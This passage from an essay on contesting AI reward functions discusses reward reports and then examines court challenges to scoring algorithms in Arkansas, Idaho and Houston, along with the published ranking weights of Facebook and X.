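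Gilbert and colleagues want developers to keep these reports up to date because a system can change after its release. They count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a possible source of reward for language models. If OpenAI had kept such a report for GPT-4o, the entry for the April 2025 update could have shown that user ratings had been added to the reward. The researchers also suggest letting a group of stakeholders demand an audit, so people outside the company could force one.

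The main worked example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and designed to learn from its users' feedback. Gilbert and colleagues compiled the report from public documents and correspondence with the designers. It raises questions such as whether conversation length counts as a measure of success, how often Meta would retrain the model and who could veto its public operation. The other examples cover a game-playing program, film recommendations and traffic control. The researchers also set up a public repository where others can contribute. The examples show that outsiders can complete much of the form when designers cooperate, but they are not evidence that companies will complete it on their own or that a user has ever changed a reward by reading a report.

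The form also cannot make a developer give a useful answer. A developer could answer "no" to its question about recourse. Because that question concerns the system's decisions and actions, a developer could also describe a process for appealing individual decisions without offering any way to object to the reward.

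## What happened when outsiders obtained the scoring rules?

No court or regulator is known to have contested a learned reward function. Outsiders have obtained other kinds of scoring rules through American lawsuits over home care, disability budgets and teachers' jobs. The rules that rank posts on Facebook and X have also become public. These ranking rules are the closest to a reward function because they put weights on outcomes that a company wants more or less of. The rules in the lawsuits scored people rather than an AI system's conduct, but the lawsuits are better evidence about contesting a rule because the people affected could take their objections to a judge.

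### Arkansas: two missing illnesses

Arkansas uses Medicaid, a public health insurance scheme, to pay for aides who help disabled people on low incomes wash, dress and eat at home. For about 17 years, nurses assessed each person and decided how many hours of help they needed. In 2016, the state's Department of Human Services switched to an algorithm that sorted people into tiers with fixed hours, according to a summary by the legal research site Midpage.

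Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016) says that 47% of participants lost hours. One of its clients was a bedridden 90-year-old woman with advanced dementia and a feeding tube, whose help fell from 46 hours a week to 35.

The algorithm's faults became known only after Legal Aid sued. The Markup (2020) reports that the vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people. AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018), a report on a workshop with the lawyers and technical experts, says that the framework behind the algorithm did not identify the two conditions and that the software also contained several coding errors.

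A nurse could notice that cerebral palsy was missing by reading a list of the criteria. A coding error wouldn't appear in that list, so somebody would have to read the code, or run a person's record through it and compare the result with what the rules require. Similarly, a published reward specification wouldn't reveal errors in the code that implements it.

The algorithm was stopped because of inadequate public notice, not because of its errors. A federal judge ruled in 2016 that the department had not properly notified recipients of the change. In a separate state case, seven recipients, including Bradley Ledgerwood, argued that it had not properly notified the public before adopting the new method. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting their hours, which the recipients said the algorithm had cut by 43% on average (Justia, *Arkansas Department of Human Services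 v. Ledgerwood*, 2017). In May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using the algorithm because it had not given adequate public notice. The algorithm had set hours for about 8,000 people (Associated Press, 2018).

An agency that loses in court for failing to give proper notice of a rule can give notice and reissue the same rule. Arkansas tried to reissue its rule within days through an emergency procedure. Griffen blocked that too, because recipients would probably have lost hours of care before anyone considered their comments, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018). He then held the department in contempt of court, but the state Supreme Court later overturned the contempt order.

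According to *Litigating Algorithms 2019 US Report* (Richardson, Schultz and Southerland, 2019), after the lawyers won, the department introduced another system with different scoring rules, which gave nurses some discretion over hours. It stopped using the word "algorithm", called the new rules "tiering logic" and left them out of the public notice. At their next assessment, under rules they hadn't read, about 30% of people in the scheme were found ineligible, although neither the eligibility criteria nor their health had changed.

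Ledgerwood's own case also shows the limits of an individual appeal. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*, a hearing officer had overturned the cut to his hours. That decision left the algorithm in place for everyone else.

### Idaho: a readable formula built on bad records

Idaho used a formula to set yearly budgets for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities. US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), the main ruling in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, describes how it worked. An assessor visited each person and filled in a form of about six pages. The software started with a fixed sum, called the constant, and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. These are the first steps for one of the plaintiffs, K.C.:

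| Item | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | $24,476.75 | $24,476.75 |
| Age | −$3,190.68 | $21,286.07 |
| Living situation | +$8,881.87 | $30,167.94 |

The formula then included further amounts for needs such as help with eating or using the toilet. Anyone who could add and subtract could check the total. The formula has the form of a table of weights, like the rubric of Gaebler and colleagues. The state derived it from records of past participants, so it is closer to a learned reward than Chaput's handwritten rules are.

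At first, people couldn't check how their budgets were calculated. The state changed the formula's constant, variables and weights in July 2011, but its notices gave only the new budget. Courthouse News reports that the benchmark fell from $54,965 to $24,476, which matches K.C.'s constant. A reader with both versions of the formula could have seen that everyone now started about $30,000 lower and asked whether the other amounts made up for it. When people asked why their budgets had dropped, the state called the formula a trade secret, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, an account by the ACLU of Idaho, which represented them. The lawyers obtained an injunction that stopped the cuts and made the formula public.

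The most serious fault was in the data rather than the formula itself. The state had started with 3,512 records and thrown out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Many of the remaining records lacked information or had identity numbers that matched nobody, and one listed a budget of $24 million. In the end, the software used 733 records. The judge put the loss at 66%, which seems to leave out the 1,300 discarded earlier. Measured against all 3,512, the loss was 79%. One region was also substantially underrepresented.

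Someone with only the table of weights would have had no reason to suspect this. The lawyers learned it by questioning the state's analyst under oath and having their own expert examine the data. For a reward learned from people's choices, the equivalent evidence would be the record of comparisons and the list of those the developer discarded.

The state replied that 733 records were enough for a statistically sound result, and that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. The judge answered that an adequate average can hide many inadequate budgets. The state itself estimated that the formula gave too little to 10% to 15% of the 3,600 people, or 360 to 540 of them. When staff could still reconsider budgets, they raised 62% of those they reviewed. This shows that staff who looked at a case often disagreed with the formula, but not that most budgets were wrong, since people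 with unusually low budgets were presumably more likely to ask for a review.

The judge ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, violating their constitutional right to due process. The two sides' experts disagreed about how to repair the formula, so he told the state to work out a plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers and to test the formula regularly, rather than changing any weights himself. A manager said the state had always meant to test it but had stopped on legal advice during the lawsuit.

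### Disputing the inputs

Idaho's formula also depended on a 20-page booklet in which assessors scored how well a person did things like copying a circle or asking for food to be passed. They added the scores by hand and transferred them to worksheets. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at their answers but couldn't copy them or use the booklet at a hearing. The publisher objected that copying would cost it sales and let people prepare for the test.

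The judge decided that the risk of mistakes outweighed these concerns, so he ordered the state to let people use the relevant pages in an appeal. He suggested a protective order to limit who else could see them. The same problem would arise with a rubric, because a reader who knows that overstating certainty has a weight of −0.5 still can't dispute a result without knowing what score the grader gave and why.

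Staff also had to decide whether someone needed more money for "health and safety". Nobody had defined the phrase, so a manager relied on her own judgment, and the state didn't tell people why she had turned them down. The judge ordered written standards and reasons. A lawyer would want roughly the same for a reward criterion such as "harmful".

A service coordinator testified that most of her clients couldn't read the notice, and none could prepare an appeal without a lot of help. She said families and care workers struggled too, because they didn't know which documents mattered. Her clients had developmental disabilities, so we can infer little about the general public from their difficulties, but other people would probably have the same trouble with the documents as the families and care workers did. The judge ruled that the state must find each person a competent helper before confirming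 a cut.

The court awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers $400,234 in fees for the first four years of the case, which it called "immensely complex". Richardson and colleagues report that the state later settled, looked for an outside firm to build a better formula, and agreed to pay the highest amounts under the existing one in the meantime. It also had to consult participants. Those conversations revealed problems with the services and the rates paid for them that correcting the formula would not have solved. In 2019, the two sides were still disputing the scope and timetable of the repair.

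### Houston: scores that nobody could check

Houston's school district rated teachers with software from the company SAS that compared their pupils' test progress with the state average. In the last step, the software divided a teacher's result by its standard error, a measure of the result's uncertainty, and put the score into one of five bands. A teacher with a result of −3 and a standard error of 1.5 would score −2.00 and be rated "below", but with a standard error of 1.49 she would score −2.01 and be rated "well below".

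A teacher could do that division herself, but she couldn't work out either number in it. SAS kept its code and equations secret, even from the district. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) notes that the teachers' expert had far more access than any teacher and still couldn't reproduce the scores. The district didn't check the scores, although it aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it considered ineffective.

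Even full access to her own file would not have let a teacher verify her score. The district told teachers that correcting one person's data would require paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's results. The judge noted that each score therefore depended on the accuracy of all the others.

The judge concluded that teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct, and allowed their claim about unfair procedure to go to trial. He didn't order SAS to reveal its secrets. If a public body can't explain high-stakes decisions because the algorithm is secret, he wrote, the remedy is to overturn the policy without revealing the secrets.

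The judge rejected the teachers' other claims, including the argument that the scores were irrational. Their own expert had accepted that the scores correlated with teachers' effect on test results, and the constitution allows governments to use what the judge called "blunt tools".

The case never went to trial, and the teachers never learned whether their scores were right. In October 2017, the district agreed to stop using the system and pay $237,000 in legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement ended dismissals based on such scores in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

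### Facebook: what is an angry face worth?

In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave internal documents to American regulators and Congress. *Five points for anger, one for a "like"* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article based on the documents, reported that from 2017 Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like.

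Anyone can have an opinion about that number without using mathematics. An angry face might mean that a post is hateful, or that it reports something people ought to be angry about. The debate is the clearest example of lay readers understanding a weight and objecting to it.

Facebook's own staff had raised the objection years earlier, and its data scientists found in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation and other low-quality material. The company lowered the weight on angry reactions in stages and set it to zero in September 2020, a year before the public learned of the weight. Unlike the staff, who had data on the weight's effects and could get it changed, outsiders had an outdated number and nobody to appeal to.

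### X: from listed weights to a learned ranker

Twitter, now X, published much of its ranking code in March 2023. A neural network estimated the probability that a user would like, reply to or report a post, among other actions. The software multiplied each probability by a weight that people had set and added the results. The documentation listed the weights, including 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply, 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with, and −369 for a report.

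Readers could use these weights to compare two posts. The probabilities here are made up, and the other terms are left out:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.5 × 0.20 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.235 |
| Provocative opinion | 5% | 4% | 0.5 × 0.05 + 13.5 × 0.04 = 0.565 |

The opinion ranks higher even though only a quarter as many people would like it. A user could object that a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, whether the reply is a thank-you or an insult.

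Outsiders also noticed labels in the code that marked whether an author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk, who owned the company. Twitter said it used the labels only to collect statistics, and it removed them. People who could search the code for a suspicious word found the labels quickly, but they couldn't tell from the code alone whether Twitter's explanation was true.

X published new code in January 2026. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, now predicts what users will do from their past activity. According to the documentation, the company has removed every hand-designed feature. The final score is still a weighted sum of these predictions. The code lists the actions that count, such as likes, replies and blocks, but X did not release the values of the weights, so readers can't work out whether replies count for more than likes.

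Publishing the weights would let outsiders repeat the calculation in the table, but it wouldn't show them how the neural network produces the probabilities. If the network has learned that insults to a certain group attract replies, that knowledge is spread over its parameters and isn't written in any line of code. The 2023 version had the same problem because its probabilities also came from a neural network. An outsider would have to test the ranker on pairs of posts, much as specialists test a neural reward model. The EU's Digital Services Act wouldn't necessarily help, since it doesn't require platforms to disclose exact weights.

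### What the effective challenges shared

| Case | How close to a reward function? | What outsiders obtained | Fault they identified | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | Distant: tiers for people's care | Code and documentation, in litigation | Mishandled cerebral palsy and diabetes; coding errors | A court stopped the algorithm because of poor notice; a new system followed |
| Idaho | Distant in purpose, similar in form: weights derived from data | Formula, individual calculations and data history | Unreliable records; no regular testing | A court ordered repair, testing and help with appeals |
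| Houston | Distant: statistical scores for teachers | General descriptions; limited access for an expert | Nobody could verify a score | The district agreed to stop using the scores |
| Facebook | Close: weights on users' reactions | Leaked internal documents | Anger counted for five likes | Facebook had already set the weight to zero |
| X | Close: weights on predicted actions | Code with weights in 2023, without their values in 2026 | Replies far outweighed likes; labels for Musk and political parties | Twitter removed the labels |

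The lawyers in Arkansas and Idaho could connect the rule to particular people because they had clients whose hours or budgets had fallen, and assessments to compare with the results. A chatbot user has no such records, and to contest a reward in the same way would need the score the grader gave to a particular answer and the scores of the alternatives.

The lawyers also had expert help. AI Now's report says that challenges based on software errors depend on access to technical information and on people who can interpret it. The lawyers didn't have to become programmers, but they needed more than the ability to read the rules. Similarly, seeing the weights didn't help people catch the mispriced apartment.

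A third advantage was access to a forum that could order a change to the rule. Idaho's hearing officers could send a decision back but could not change a budget, whereas the federal court could require a better formula. Richardson and colleagues describe a juvenile case in Washington, DC, where a judge refused to consider a score for a young defendant's risk of violence because it lacked scientific support. His decision applied only to that defendant, and other judges kept using the score.

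Finally, a fault is easier to contest if someone can state it in a sentence. In Oregon, lawyers discovered that the state had written a 30% cut for everyone into the software that set disabled people's hours of care. Richardson and colleagues report that the state, which had no legal justification for the cut and knew about the Idaho ruling, quickly agreed to restore the hours. Omissions are harder to spot, but comparing several rules written for the same purpose can reveal them. *Calculated Need*, by Osman, Paul and Weil, makes this kind of comparison for five states' home-care algorithms.

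The Houston case fits the four conditions least well. The teachers couldn't run their records through the rule, their expert couldn't reproduce the results, and nobody identified a wrong score. They succeeded anyway because the law entitled them to enough detail to show any error, and the secrecy kept them from getting it. The four conditions therefore describe how outsiders find and correct a fault. Outsiders can stop the use of a secret rule without meeting all four, provided that the people it affects have a right to check it.

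An objector needs a legal rule that the fault breaks, as well as a fault that people can understand. In a Florida lawsuit that the Houston judge discussed, some teachers complained that the state rated them using tests in subjects they didn't teach. The fault was easy to understand, but they lost because the court found that a reasonable official could still think the ratings would improve teaching. In Arkansas, the lawyers found real errors, but they won because the state hadn't given proper public notice.

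The American cases relied on constitutional and administrative law that binds public bodies and protects benefits and jobs. That law usually wouldn't cover a private chatbot developer's reward function, and the GDPR's right to an explanation might not either. The cases also include few failures. Lawyers who obtained a rule and found nothing wrong with it had little reason to say so publicly, so these cases can't show how often reading a rule leads to a successful challenge.
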